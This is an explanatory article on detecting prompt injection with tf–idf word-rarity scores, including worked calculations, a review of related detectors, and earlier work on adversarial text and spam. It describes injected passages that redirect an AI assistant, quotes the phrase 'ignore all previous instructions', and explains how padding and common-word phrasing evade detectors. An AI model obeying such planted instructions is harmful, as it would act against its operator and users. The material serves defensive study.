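# Scoring rare words to screen user messages and retrieved documents for injected instructions

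## Hidden instructions and the idea of scoring rare words

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The attack uses a piece of text to get the model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend. Someone may type the text into a chat window, or it may be in a web page, e-mail or file that the system reads. Developers try to catch such text before it reaches the model, and one of the methods that needs the least computing power is to score how unusual its words are. A program looks up each word in a table made from a large collection of ordinary writing, gives rare words high scores and common words low ones, and flags the text if its overall score is unusual. The scoring method comes from search engines, where it is called tf–idf.

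### How outside text reaches a model

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of injection detectors for agents that browse the web, describes how these agents work. At each step, the model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, an observation of the current page and sometimes a record of its earlier actions. It outputs one action, such as clicking a button. The page changes, and the process repeats with a new observation. The observation may be a screenshot or text, including the page's raw HTML code, which contains much that a human visitor never sees.

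Other systems draw on a store of documents. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes the usual steps. The system converts the user's question and each stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the handful of documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. It places those documents in the model's input beside the question, and the model then writes an answer or calls a tool. A retrieved document is any web page, file or passage that a system fetches and places in the model's input.

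*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the joining step as F(p‖d), where the model F runs on the developer's prompt p with the data d appended as more text. In an agent, the controller (the ordinary software around the model) assembles the input from user prompts, past conversation, tool calls and their results, as *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes. Developers often put markers around each part to show where it came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful engineering practice, but they are not a hard security boundary.

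Databases once had a similar weakness. A website visitor could type a command into a form field, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part of a query is a command and which part is only a value. In December 2025 David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the same repair may never exist for language models, because they have no separate category of "data" or "instruction" and only predict the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to the grammar of database languages, which separates code from data in a way that English grammar does not.

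*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a stronger result: perfect prevention is impossible in any model that handles instructions and data through one shared representation with no enforced separation between them. Part of the proof is that people can phrase the same instruction in endlessly many ways, and finite training cannot guarantee that a model treats them all alike. A detector that relies on words faces the same endless range of phrasings. David C lists detection among the measures that can lower the risk, but puts more weight on limiting what the system can do once an attack gets through.

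Injections can be direct or indirect, and the difference affects how a screen should work. Suppose a furniture shop runs a chat assistant with instructions to discuss only orders and deliveries. If a customer types a message that gets it to write a limerick, that is a direct injection. In David C's example of an indirect injection, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The recruiter did not write that line and may never see it. The screen has to compare the customer's message with other chat messages, which are mostly short and informal, but the CV with long documents full of names, dates and job titles.

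### From search ranking to alarm

The scoring starts from a reference corpus, the collection of texts against which a word counts as common or rare. If the corpus holds N documents, the document frequency of a word, df, is the number of those documents that contain it. Its inverse document frequency is

idf = ln(N / df).

In a corpus of one million documents, a word that appears in half of them has an idf of 0.69, and one that appears in only a hundred has an idf of 9.2. A word found in every document has an idf of zero. Repetition within a document doesn't change df, so a word that occurs five hundred times in one file and nowhere else has a df of 1. Term frequency, tf, is the number of times a word occurs in the text being examined, and tf–idf is tf multiplied by idf.

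Spärck Jones (1972) introduced the idea behind idf in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, as a way to rank search results. Librarians had judged a term's specificity by its meaning, so "cocoa" was more specific than "beverage". She proposed to measure it by use instead, because a word that appears in most of a collection doesn't help tell its documents apart, however precise its meaning. Her original formula gave whole-number weights. In a test collection of 200 documents, a word that occurred in 90 had a weight of 2 and one that occurred in three had a weight of 7, so a document that shared rare words with a query ranked above one that shared the same number of common words. The weighting improved performance substantially on all three collections she tried.

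Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* (2004), credits the pairing of idf with term frequency mainly to later experiments at Cornell. He also interprets idf in terms of probability. The fraction df/N estimates the probability that a randomly picked document contains the word, and idf is minus the logarithm of that probability. If words occurred independently, the probability of finding several together would be the product of their separate probabilities, so their idf values would add. The sum for a text would then measure how improbable it is that a randomly picked document contains all those words.

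Read this way, idf measures surprise, but only loosely. Adding the scores of several words treats them as independent, yet a document that contains "plaintiff" probably contains "defendant" too. Robertson also points out that df/N is a probability over documents, so it is the wrong one for a score that counts repeated occurrences, which needs a probability over positions in running text. Finally, a search engine weights only the words in the query, so the query determines which rare words matter. A screen has no query, so every rare word raises the score, regardless of its role in the text.

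Common words add almost nothing to the score. Spärck Jones had reason to be wary of ignoring them, because when she dropped the most frequent terms from her searches, the share of relevant documents the system could reach fell by at least 30 per cent. An injection may also be written in common words.

Computer security researchers began using tf–idf weights in the early 2000s. In *Using Text Categorization Techniques for Intrusion Detection*, Liao and Vemuri (2002) treated each running program as a document and each of its requests to the operating system as a word. They compared new programs with records of normal ones and flagged those that did not closely resemble any of them. Reuning (2004), in *Applying Term Weight Techniques to Event Log Analysis for Intrusion Detection*, used a method closer to the screening discussed here. He treated each line of a computer's log as a document, added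 up the weights of its words, and flagged any line whose total passed a threshold.

Both looked for anomalies rather than matching the signatures of known attacks. As Liao and Vemuri explain, signature matching works well on known attacks but poorly on new ones. An anomaly detector can catch a new attack, but it can't distinguish an intruder's unusual behaviour from an authorised user's, so it tends to produce many false alarms.

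Scoring rare words takes little computation. Reuning kept his idf values in a lookup table, so scoring a text took little more computation than splitting it into words, whereas all five of the individual text detectors that Liu, Wang and colleagues tested run the text through a language model. A rarity score also needs no labelled attacks, only ordinary text, which most organisations have in quantity. And since the score is a sum of contributions from single words, an operator can list the largest contributions and quickly see whether the alarm came from the name of a chemical or from a word that doesn't belong in the document.

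### Choices that turn idf into a screen

A rarity score is a single number for a text, computed without labelled attacks. The commonest form is the mean idf of the words:

score = (1/L) × Σ tf × idf,

where the sum runs over the distinct words of the text and L is its length in words. Almost everything in this formula is open to adjustment, and the adjustments interact.

The choice of reference corpus matters most because it determines which words count as rare. A hospital's discharge letters look unusual compared with a general sample of the web, but if the reference is the hospital's own files, a passage about software permissions stands out instead. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), which defines a keyword-anomaly score as mean idf, notes that words such as "bypass" are rare in general collections and common in technical security ones. Past user messages are the natural comparison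 for a chat assistant, but they may already contain attacks, and each attack makes the vocabulary of the next look slightly more ordinary. Reuning's training logs had this problem, since one of his three weeks of supposedly normal data included simulated intrusions.

A scorer can count single words or pairs of neighbouring words. Pairs can reveal odd combinations of common words. For example, "system" and "prompt" are both common, but "system prompt" rarely appears outside writing about language models. However, counting pairs requires a much larger table, and many harmless pairs will look rare because the corpus happens not to contain them.

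The idf values must then be combined into one score. A plain sum gives longer texts higher scores. Reuning found that long start-up messages reached totals above 100 mostly because they had so many words, and he got slightly better results after dividing by the number of terms. But the resulting mean can miss a short injection in a long document, since twenty injected words in a page of two thousand make up one per cent of it and barely move the average. The maximum, which is the idf of the rarest word, avoids this dilution but allows one misspelling or product code to get a text flagged. An average over the k highest values, say the top ten, is a compromise between the mean and the maximum.

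Another remedy for dilution is to score a sliding window of perhaps fifty words instead of the whole text, so that a short injection fills most of at least one window. However, more windows mean more chances of a false alarm. Liu and colleagues combined several language-model detectors into one, which wrongly flagged 2.48 per cent of harmless comments and issue reports. Their pages held 6.7 such segments on average, so if the errors were independent, about 15.5 per cent of harmless pages would contain at least one false alarm. Overlapping windows share words, which makes their errors less independent, so with a rarity score the share of harmless texts flagged would grow somewhat more slowly as windows were added, but it would still grow.

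Words that never appear in the corpus need their own rule, because their df is zero and the idf formula divides by df. Liao and Vemuri could treat any unknown item as an attack because their "vocabulary" was only fifty distinct system calls. Human language has no such limit, since new surnames, typing errors and order numbers appear every day. Reuning judged that the same rule would give an analyst of log text far too many false alarms. He gave unseen words a value 5 per cent above that of the rarest known word, and excluded constantly changing items such as message numbers. With a million documents, the rarest known word has an idf of 13.8 and an unseen word gets 14.5. Robertson discusses a variant that adds 0.5 to both N and df, which also gives 14.5. With either method, a text with many unfamiliar names will score high unless the screen skips names.

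The last step is to set the threshold, which an operator can do without having seen any attacks. The operator scores a few thousand harmless texts from outside the corpus and chooses the value that only one in a hundred exceeds. That should keep false alarms to about 1 per cent on similar traffic, but only a test on attacks can show how many the screen will catch. The threshold is also specific to its corpus, although modest growth in the corpus does little harm. Reuning's list of known terms kept growing for three weeks, but the highest weight in it changed little after the first week.

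### A rarity score, a trained classifier and a keyword list

A rarity score is easily confused with two other detectors that use the same word counts. All three add up a contribution from each word in the text and compare the total with a threshold, but their weights come from different sources.

A rarity score weights each word only by its inverse document frequency (idf) in a corpus. It detects unfamiliar vocabulary, which may appear in a prompt injection or in a page of Latin botanical names.

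A tf–idf classifier is trained on texts labeled as attacks or harmless. A learning procedure such as logistic regression gives each word a weight in addition to its idf weight, positive if the word appeared more in the attacks and negative if it appeared more in the harmless texts. A common word like "instead" can therefore get a large positive weight, while an extremely rare word can get a weight near zero because it never appeared in an attack. Such a classifier detects resemblance to the attacks it was trained on, so its good results are weak evidence about whether rarity is a useful signal.

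A classifier may detect only attacks that closely resemble its training examples. Liu and colleagues trained one on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) instead of tf–idf features. After training on examples from one family of attacks, it caught 90 per cent of the remaining examples from that family and none from any other.

A fixed keyword list needs only a person to write it. It flags only exact matches to the listed words or phrases, regardless of how common they are. David C advises developers to be wary of this approach, arguing that an attacker can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways without the listed phrase.

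Some systems use tf–idf in other ways. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents a defence for document stores in which an attacker has planted false passages. These passages tend to share particular keywords, and tf–idf helps the system find the cluster they form among the retrieved documents. Because the defence relies on repetition across passages, its success or failure is little evidence of whether unusual words can distinguish a single text.

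### Counting hits and false alarms

Four measures describe how well these detectors perform. In this invented example, a screen examines 1,000 texts, 20 of which are attacks, with the following results.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless texts | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks. The detector flagged 64 texts and 15 were attacks, so precision is 23 per cent, with roughly three false alarms for every true one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.36.

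Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the 1,000 texts had been attacks, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would have had a precision of 94 per cent and an F1 of 0.83. Many test sets contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does, so a screen with a high F1 on such a set can still raise mostly false alarms in use.

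The two early intrusion detectors had very different results. Liao and Vemuri's method caught all 35 attacks in its test while flagging 23 of 5,285 normal processes, a false-positive rate of 0.44 per cent. Reuning's system, at a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, which he called conservative, could flag over a hundred log lines a day as possible intrusions, and he concluded that it would be almost unusable in practice. The studies used different methods and data, so the gap has more than one cause. One is that Reuning was scoring open-ended text, and single messages show the effect. On one machine, a line produced by a real attack had a length-adjusted score of 7.6, while a routine notice that the clock had synchronised scored 9.7, so any threshold that caught the attack would also have flagged the notice.

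## A worked calculation: one web page scored against two corpora

Suppose a travel company runs an assistant that reads web pages and plans trips. Before a page reaches the model, a screen computes its rarity score from a reference corpus of 100,000 travel pages. One page the assistant tries to read is a 1,000-word guide to a stretch of coast, and someone has added a 20-word passage to it that addresses the assistant. The passage includes the words "override", "prompt", "credentials" and "exfiltrate" (to smuggle data out of a system). The numbers in this example are illustrative.

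"Override" appears in 50 of the 100,000 pages, so its idf is ln(100,000 / 50) = ln 2,000 = 7.60. "Prompt" appears in 500, mostly in pages that praise prompt service, and has an idf of 5.30. "Credentials" appears in 200 pages (6.21) and "exfiltrate" in two (10.82). The average idf of the four words is 7.48.

The base of the logarithm does not affect how texts rank, as the 2008 textbook section *Inverse document frequency* notes. Switching to base 10 would divide every score and the threshold by 2.3.

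The rarest words have the least reliable idf values. If "exfiltrate" had happened to appear on one page of the corpus instead of two, its idf would be 11.51, a rise of 0.69. One fewer page containing "override" would raise that word's idf by only 0.02.

### Twenty words in a thousand

The guide's own 1,000 words have a mean idf of 3.0. Let the 20 words of the passage average 7.5, about the same as the four words above. The mean for the whole page is then

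(1,000 × 3.0 + 20 × 7.5) / 1,020 = 3.09.

Whether a rise of 0.09 is noticeable depends on how much clean pages vary. If their means are normally distributed around 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold of 3.70 flags 1 per cent of them. Adding the passage raises a page's chance of crossing that threshold from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

A 50-word window that holds the whole passage has only 30 other words to dilute it:

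(30 × 3.0 + 20 × 7.5) / 50 = 4.8.

Scores vary more among clean windows than among clean pages because each window's score is an average over fewer words, so we assume a standard deviation of 0.5. The passage moves its window's score by 3.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 when the whole page is scored. If the threshold is 4.16, which 1 per cent of clean windows exceed, the window with the passage exceeds it about 90 per cent of the time.

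This only works if some window holds the whole passage. With windows laid end to end, a boundary could cut the passage in half, leaving two windows that each score 3.9. Starting a new window every 25 words ensures that at least one contains all 20 words.

Dilution also affects detectors that don't measure rarity. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested trained detectors on planted instructions, first alone and then inside legal contracts. Most of the detectors read the contracts in windows of 512 tokens (words or word fragments). One detector, ProtectAI v1, flagged three of four blunt instructions alone, but only 2 per cent of the documents made by placing those three in 60 contracts. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged two of the four alone, and still flagged 90 per cent of the contracts that contained them.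 A trained detector can therefore learn to pick out a short passage from its surroundings, but a mean always dilutes the passage in proportion to the length of the text.

### More windows, more false alarms

With a new window every 25 words, a clean page of 1,000 words has 39 windows, and a false alarm in any of them flags the page. If each window has a false-positive rate of p and the errors are independent, the rate for a page with N windows is

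1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 1 per cent and N = 39, that comes to 32 per cent, so the 90 per cent recall above would cost the company about a third of its harmless pages. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, give this formula and also turn it round. To keep the page-level rate at a target α, each window may have a false-positive rate of only

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

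For a target of 1 per cent of pages, each window's rate must be about 0.026 per cent. On the assumed normal curve, this raises the threshold from 4.16 to 4.74, so the window containing the passage now crosses it only 55 per cent of the time.

| Score used | Clean average | With passage | Standard deviation | Threshold for flagging 1% of clean pages | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of whole page | 3.0 | 3.09 | 0.3 | 3.70 | 2% |
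| Highest of 39 windows | 3.0 per window | 4.8 in one window | 0.5 per window | 4.74 | 55% |

Windows still work far better than the page mean in this example, but the example favours them, since twenty words of real prose would include several common ones like "the" and "to". If ten of the passage's words had an idf of 0.5 and the other ten averaged 7.5, the passage would average 4.0 and its window 3.4. That window would cross the 4.74 threshold about 0.4 per cent of the time.

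Szczepaniak and colleagues measured the effect of multiple windows with DeFuse, a trained classifier that scores a 15-word window starting at every fifth word and keeps the highest score. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 6.4 per cent of clean 20-word documents, 30.6 per cent of 100-word ones, 98.4 per cent of 1,000-word ones and all 2,000-word ones. Yet it ranked attacks above clean documents almost as well at 2,000 words as at 20. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean text, fell only from 1.0000 to 0.9978. The fixed threshold caused the rise in false positives, and Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend one that depends on length.

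Their figures also show how much the formula overstates the false alarm rate when windows overlap. A 20-word document has two windows, so a false alarm rate of 6.4 per cent implies about 3.3 per cent per window if errors are independent. At that rate, the 18 windows of a 100-word document should produce false alarms in 45 per cent of clean documents, but the measured rate was 30.6 per cent.

The calculation also assumes a normal curve for convenience. The 4.74 threshold is about 3.5 standard deviations above the clean mean, and some real detectors set their thresholds this way. *MEMSAD* (2026), for example, describes a detector for poisoned entries in an agent's memory that flags any entry scoring more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the benign mean, though it scores similarity of meaning rather than rarity. On travel pages, rare place names tend to cluster, so more clean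 windows would score very high than a normal curve predicts. It would be safer for the operator to set the threshold from the highest-scoring windows on real clean pages.

Changing the window's length mostly trades one kind of error for another. Longer windows bring back dilution, and a 200-word window containing the original passage scores only 3.45. Shorter windows have more variable scores, and there are more of them, so false alarms become more likely. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *LongPIBench*. They split long papers, CVs, code changes and e-mail threads into segments and ran existing detectors on each one, though none of these detectors used rarity scores. Smaller segments missed fewer injections but greatly increased false alarms, larger ones did the reverse, and no size gave a good balance for any detector.

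### The same passage against a security corpus

Now suppose the company replaces its reference corpus with 100,000 pages about computer security. "Override" appears in 5,000 of these, so its idf falls to ln 20 = 3.00. The other words are also more common in this corpus.

| Word | Travel pages containing it | idf | Security pages containing it | idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| override | 50 | 7.60 | 5,000 | 3.00 |
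| prompt | 500 | 5.30 | 10,000 | 2.30 |
| credentials | 200 | 6.21 | 8,000 | 2.53 |
| exfiltrate | 2 | 10.82 | 1,000 | 4.61 |
| Mean | | 7.48 | | 3.11 |

If the rest of the passage changes similarly, its mean drops from 7.5 to about 3.1, although not a word of it is different.

The guide's own words now score higher, because security pages seldom mention ferries, coves or guesthouses. If they average 5.0, a clean window scores 5.0 and the window with the passage scores (30 × 5.0 + 20 × 3.1) / 50 = 4.24, so the injection is the most ordinary-looking part of the page. The old threshold of 4.74 would flag most of the clean windows and usually let the injected one through.

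A firm whose assistant reads security advisories would naturally choose a security corpus as its reference, though that corpus would be wrong for a travel company. If those advisories average 3.0 against it, a window containing the passage scores 3.04, barely more than a clean one. Even with the right corpus, the firm can't detect the attack, because its harmless documents use the same words. Thornton measured a gap of this kind between a security forum and Wikipedia.

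### A stock phrase made of common words

The most familiar injection phrase is "ignore all previous instructions", and each of its words would fit naturally on a travel page, since guides mention previous visits and instructions for collecting keys. Suppose "all" appears in 90,000 of the travel pages, "previous" in 15,000, "instructions" in 8,000 and "ignore" in 4,000. Their idf values are 0.11, 1.90, 2.53 and 3.22, with a mean of 1.94. Since the guide averages 3.0, adding the phrase slightly lowers its score.

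The phrase is rare because of its combination of words. Robertson leaves open whether a "term" is a word or a phrase, and the idf formula works for either, so the screen can keep a table of neighbouring word pairs. If "ignore all" appears in 40 travel pages, "all previous" in 300 and "previous instructions" in five, their idf values are 7.82, 5.81 and 9.90, and the mean is 7.84.

The drawback is that most possible pairs never appear in the corpus. The textbook chapter *Statistical Inference* (2011) calculates that a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 400 million pairs and 8 trillion triples. The travel corpus, at 1,000 words a page, contains about 100 million neighbouring pairs, so at least three quarters of the possible pairs would be missing even if none repeated. Real writing repeats many pairs, so even more would be missing. Shakespeare's works use about 29,000 distinct words, which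 could form about 845 million pairs, but contain only about 300,000 of them.

Harmless pages therefore contain many rare pairs. Suppose that 15 of the 49 pairs in a typical clean window appear in fewer than 50 pages each. The stock phrase adds two such pairs, "ignore all" and "previous instructions". The count could easily vary by three or four between clean windows, so two more would not stand out. The mean for pairs has the same problem, because ordinary pairs are much rarer than ordinary words. The phrase's 7.84 should be compared with the mean for pairs on clean pages, which would be well above the guide's 3.0 for single words.

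An operator could give "previous instructions" extra weight because attackers are known to use it, but that amounts to adding a keyword list.

### Same score, different meaning

A score based on single words depends only on which words a text contains and how often. *Term frequency and weighting*, from the same textbook as the idf section, gives the example of "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary", which are identical if word order is ignored. On the travel assistant's pages, "the assistant must ask the guest before paying" and "the guest must ask the assistant before paying" would get the same score, though the first leaves the decision to the guest and the second to the assistant. The word "prompt" also has the same idf whether it describes a waiter or refers to a model's input.

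No threshold can separate attacks from clean texts if their scores have the same distribution. Let S be the score and t the threshold. Recall is the probability that S > t for an attack, and the false-positive rate is the probability that S > t for a clean text. With identical distributions, these probabilities are equal for every t, so a threshold that flags 5 per cent of clean texts also catches 5 per cent of attacks. Among 980 harmless texts and 20 attacks, it would catch one attack and raise 49 false alarms, which is what the operator could expect from picking 50 texts at random. The AUC would be 0.5. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) explains that a score with this AUC can't distinguish the two distributions at all.

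Partly overlapping distributions also limit detection. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software for spotting machine-written essays, gives a general bound: a detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. With the normal curves assumed earlier, it is about 0.12 for the mean of the whole travel page, so recall can be at most about 12 percentage points above the false-positive rate at any threshold. For a single clean window compared with the one that holds the original passage, the distance is 0.93.

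The limit applies to the score, and a detector that uses whole sentences may still separate attacks from clean texts with identical rarity scores, because a single number omits most of what distinguishes one page from another. Equal averages are also not enough to hide an attack completely, because the whole distribution has to match. A passage made only of very common words could score unusually low, and an operator could flag low scores as well as high ones. Flagging low scores would help little in the travel example, where twenty words averaging 1.94, like the stock phrase, would bring a window down to 2.58, less than one standard deviation below the clean mean.

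*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tests a related method, a detector that looks for abrupt changes in word use within a document and so needs no outside corpus. The detector caught none of the 30 injections, all of which imitated the style of the surrounding text. It also flagged two of the four harmless wiki pages, because moving from a bulleted list to ordinary prose changes the mix of words too. The test had only 20 harmless documents in total, which came from templates, so the result shows a weakness but doesn't give a reliable error rate.

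### Harmless text that scores high

Harmless text also contains rare words. If a misspelling such as "accommodaton" appears in four travel pages, its idf is 10.13, almost as high as that of "exfiltrate". A menu quoted in Finnish scores high because even the Finnish word for "and" is rare in an English corpus. Suppose the coastal guide lists 20 small Welsh railway stations whose names average 9.0. A window with that list and 30 ordinary words scores 5.4, above the injected passage's 4.8, so any threshold low enough to catch the injected passage also flags the list of stations.

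Trained detectors also raise false alarms on specialist writing. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports a test of a word-based classifier, trained on labelled attacks, on 2,386 harmless security documents. They included white papers and write-ups of hacking exercises, and many quoted or discussed attacks. The classifier flagged 51.9 per cent of them at its normal threshold and 12.3 per cent at a much stricter one. A rarity score based on travel pages would probably flag many of these documents too, since they are full of words like "override" and "exfiltrate". Switching to a security corpus would remove many of those false alarms, but it would also reduce the idf of "override" to 3.00 when the word appears in an attack.

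## Earlier detectors built on word frequency: altered text, spam and pasted passages

Researchers used word frequencies to detect manipulated text well before anyone hid instructions for language models. They looked for reviews altered to mislead a classifier, spam, and essays with copied passages. None of their detectors scores text by word rarity alone, though one measure from plagiarism research comes close. Each detector's success depended largely on whether the attacker, spammer or plagiarist had to use rare words.

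### Synonyms that mislead a classifier

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. In a synonym attack, someone swaps a few words of a review for near-synonyms until the classifier gives the wrong answer, though the review still means roughly the same to a human reader. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues found that the new words were usually much rarer than the ones they replaced, and built a detector on that difference.

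Mozes and colleagues ran four attacks on long reviews from IMDb and on single sentences from the SST-2 collection. Their main target was RoBERTa, a language model trained further to classify reviews, which got 93.4 per cent of the IMDb reviews right. The strongest attack, PWWS, cut that to 41.0 per cent. The table's two count columns show how often a typical word occurs in the IMDb training data (a geometric mean, converted from the logarithms they report). Recall is calculated for successful attacks only.

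| Attack | Count of replaced word | Count of substitute | Recall, IMDb | Recall, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | about 2,000 | about 30 | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| Most damaging synonyms | about 2,000 | about 40 | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| Genetic search | about 700 | about 40 | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| PWWS | about 1,000 | about 80 | 76.4% | 65.6% |

Even the attack that picked synonyms at random ended up with rare words, so the rarity comes from the available synonyms, not the attacker's preferences. A word that occurs 2,000 times has few synonyms as common as itself and many that hardly anyone uses. *Less is More* (2023) extends the finding to sequences of neighbouring words, which also tend to become less frequent after a synonym attack.

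Some of the substitutes never occurred in the training data, and they account for part of the gap between the original words and their substitutes. On SST-2, the gap was 0.9 to 1.4 standard deviations with these unseen words and 0.4 to 0.6 without them. On IMDb, it was large either way.

The detector, called frequency-guided word substitution, starts by looking up how often each word of the input occurs in the classifier's training data and marking those below a threshold. For each marked word it gathers candidates from a thesaurus and from a table of words with similar meanings, and picks the most frequent one. If that candidate is more common than the original word, it takes the original's place. The classifier then judges both versions. Let X be the input, X′ the version with commoner words, y the label the classifier gave to X, and f its confidence in that label. The detector flags X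 if

f(X) − f(X′) > γ,

where γ is a second threshold. In one example from SST-2, an attack had changed "smart" and "sweet" to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and the classifier called a favourable sentence negative with 56.3 per cent confidence. The detector put "smart" and "sweet" back. The classifier now called the sentence positive with 99.9 per cent confidence, so its confidence in "negative" had dropped by about 56 points.

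This check flags a text only if the classifier reaches a different decision without the rare words. A review full of rare words can therefore pass, as can many other harmless texts that a rarity score would flag. However, the check needs a classifier decision to compare, and there is none when a web page is screened before the model reads it.

Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that the detector flagged no more than 10 per cent of unaltered texts in a validation set. On the test sets, the false-positive rate was 9.3 per cent for IMDb and 11.4 per cent for SST-2. When they held the rate to 1 or 5 per cent, recall ranged from 33.6 to 90.0 per cent on IMDb and from 31.7 to 67.2 per cent on SST-2, depending on the attack. They also used examples of one attack to choose the frequency threshold, so the method relies more on attack data than a rarity score does.

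Using word frequency improved detection over a simpler method that replaced only words missing from the training data and chose replacements without regard to how common they were. Against PWWS attacks on one older type of classifier, frequency-guided substitution reached an F1 of 0.84 on IMDb, compared with 0.45 for the simpler method.

The published errors resemble those on the travel pages. In one false alarm, the detector treated the skateboarder Tony Hawk's name as a pair of rare words and changed it to "kevin pitch". This and a few similar changes reversed the classifier's prediction for a genuine sentence. In one miss, the attack had changed "old" to "ancient", which was common enough to stay above the threshold, so the detector changed nothing and the attack succeeded.

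An attacker who knows about the detector might avoid rare words on purpose. Mozes and colleagues tried restricting the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. The attacks became substantially weaker, because few synonyms met the condition. They gave no figures from these preliminary trials and left open whether the detector would catch the attacks that still worked.

Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, called frequency-guided substitution the state of the art and reported that their own detector did better on many tasks. Their detector looks for traces that an attack leaves in the classifier's internal representation of a sentence. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, compared several detectors on 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. A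 detector that estimates how typical a text's internal representation is had the highest AUC in 29 of them. Both groups also tested attackers who knew about the defence, but only against their own detectors, which don't count words. Raina and Gales found that such attacks were only a fraction as strong as the original.

Misspellings are another weakness of frequency-guided substitution. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) left out the method's results on attacks that alter letters, because it could not find synonyms for some of the altered words. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes the method as a baseline but describes it as suitable only for attacks that swap whole words. A plain rarity score should be better at detecting altered spellings, but it would also flag ordinary typos.

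### Ordinary words added to spam

A spam message has to mention what it is selling, and filters soon learned to recognize those words. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes two ways spammers responded. Some garbled the product names, which turned words common in spam into rare ones. Others left the sales pitch unchanged and added words typical of legitimate mail.

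Lowd and Meek measured how the added words affected two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both learn a weight for each word from labelled messages, so they closely resemble the trained tf–idf classifier and do not measure rarity. Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and fixed the false-positive rate at 10 per cent.

In one study, an attacker with no access to the filter had to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 to get it past maximum entropy. An attacker who could send the filter tens of thousands of test messages needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, but it gave a few words very large weights, which made it easier to mislead once an attacker had found those words.

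Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, perhaps because so much spam already contained them. Common English words did get spam past the filter, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. A word's frequency in general English was therefore a poor guide to its weight in a filter trained on mail.

This padding would affect a rarity score differently. Since idf is never negative, extra words can't lower the sum of a message's idf values, their maximum, or the average of the ten highest. They do lower the mean, as the thousand ordinary words of the coastal guide did in the travel example. An operator worried about padding therefore has a reason to avoid the mean, although the alternatives have other faults, and none of them helps if the message contains no rare words.

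Retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. Their attacks reduced the amount of spam that a naive Bayes filter blocked by 63 to 87 per cent, and the amount that a maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99 per cent. After retraining on messages that included the attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. A rarity score cannot be fixed this way, because adding known attacks to its reference corpus makes later attacks look more ordinary.

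Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided each message into parts and treated the message as spam if any part looked like spam. They used 36,674 e-mails in order of arrival, training on one batch and testing on the next. Each filter was a trained tf–idf classifier with 500 terms. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in each test batch and measured recall at 90 per cent precision.

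| Filter | Recall with no added words | Recall with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Words sorted by type | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Half of the spam had no added words, so a filter that caught all the untouched messages and none of the padded ones would have a recall of 0.500. The ordinary filters had come close to that. Splitting each message in half, a cruder version of the sliding window, helped somewhat. The best method ignored the position of words and sorted them into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. This put the added words in their own group, where they could not offset the sales pitch.

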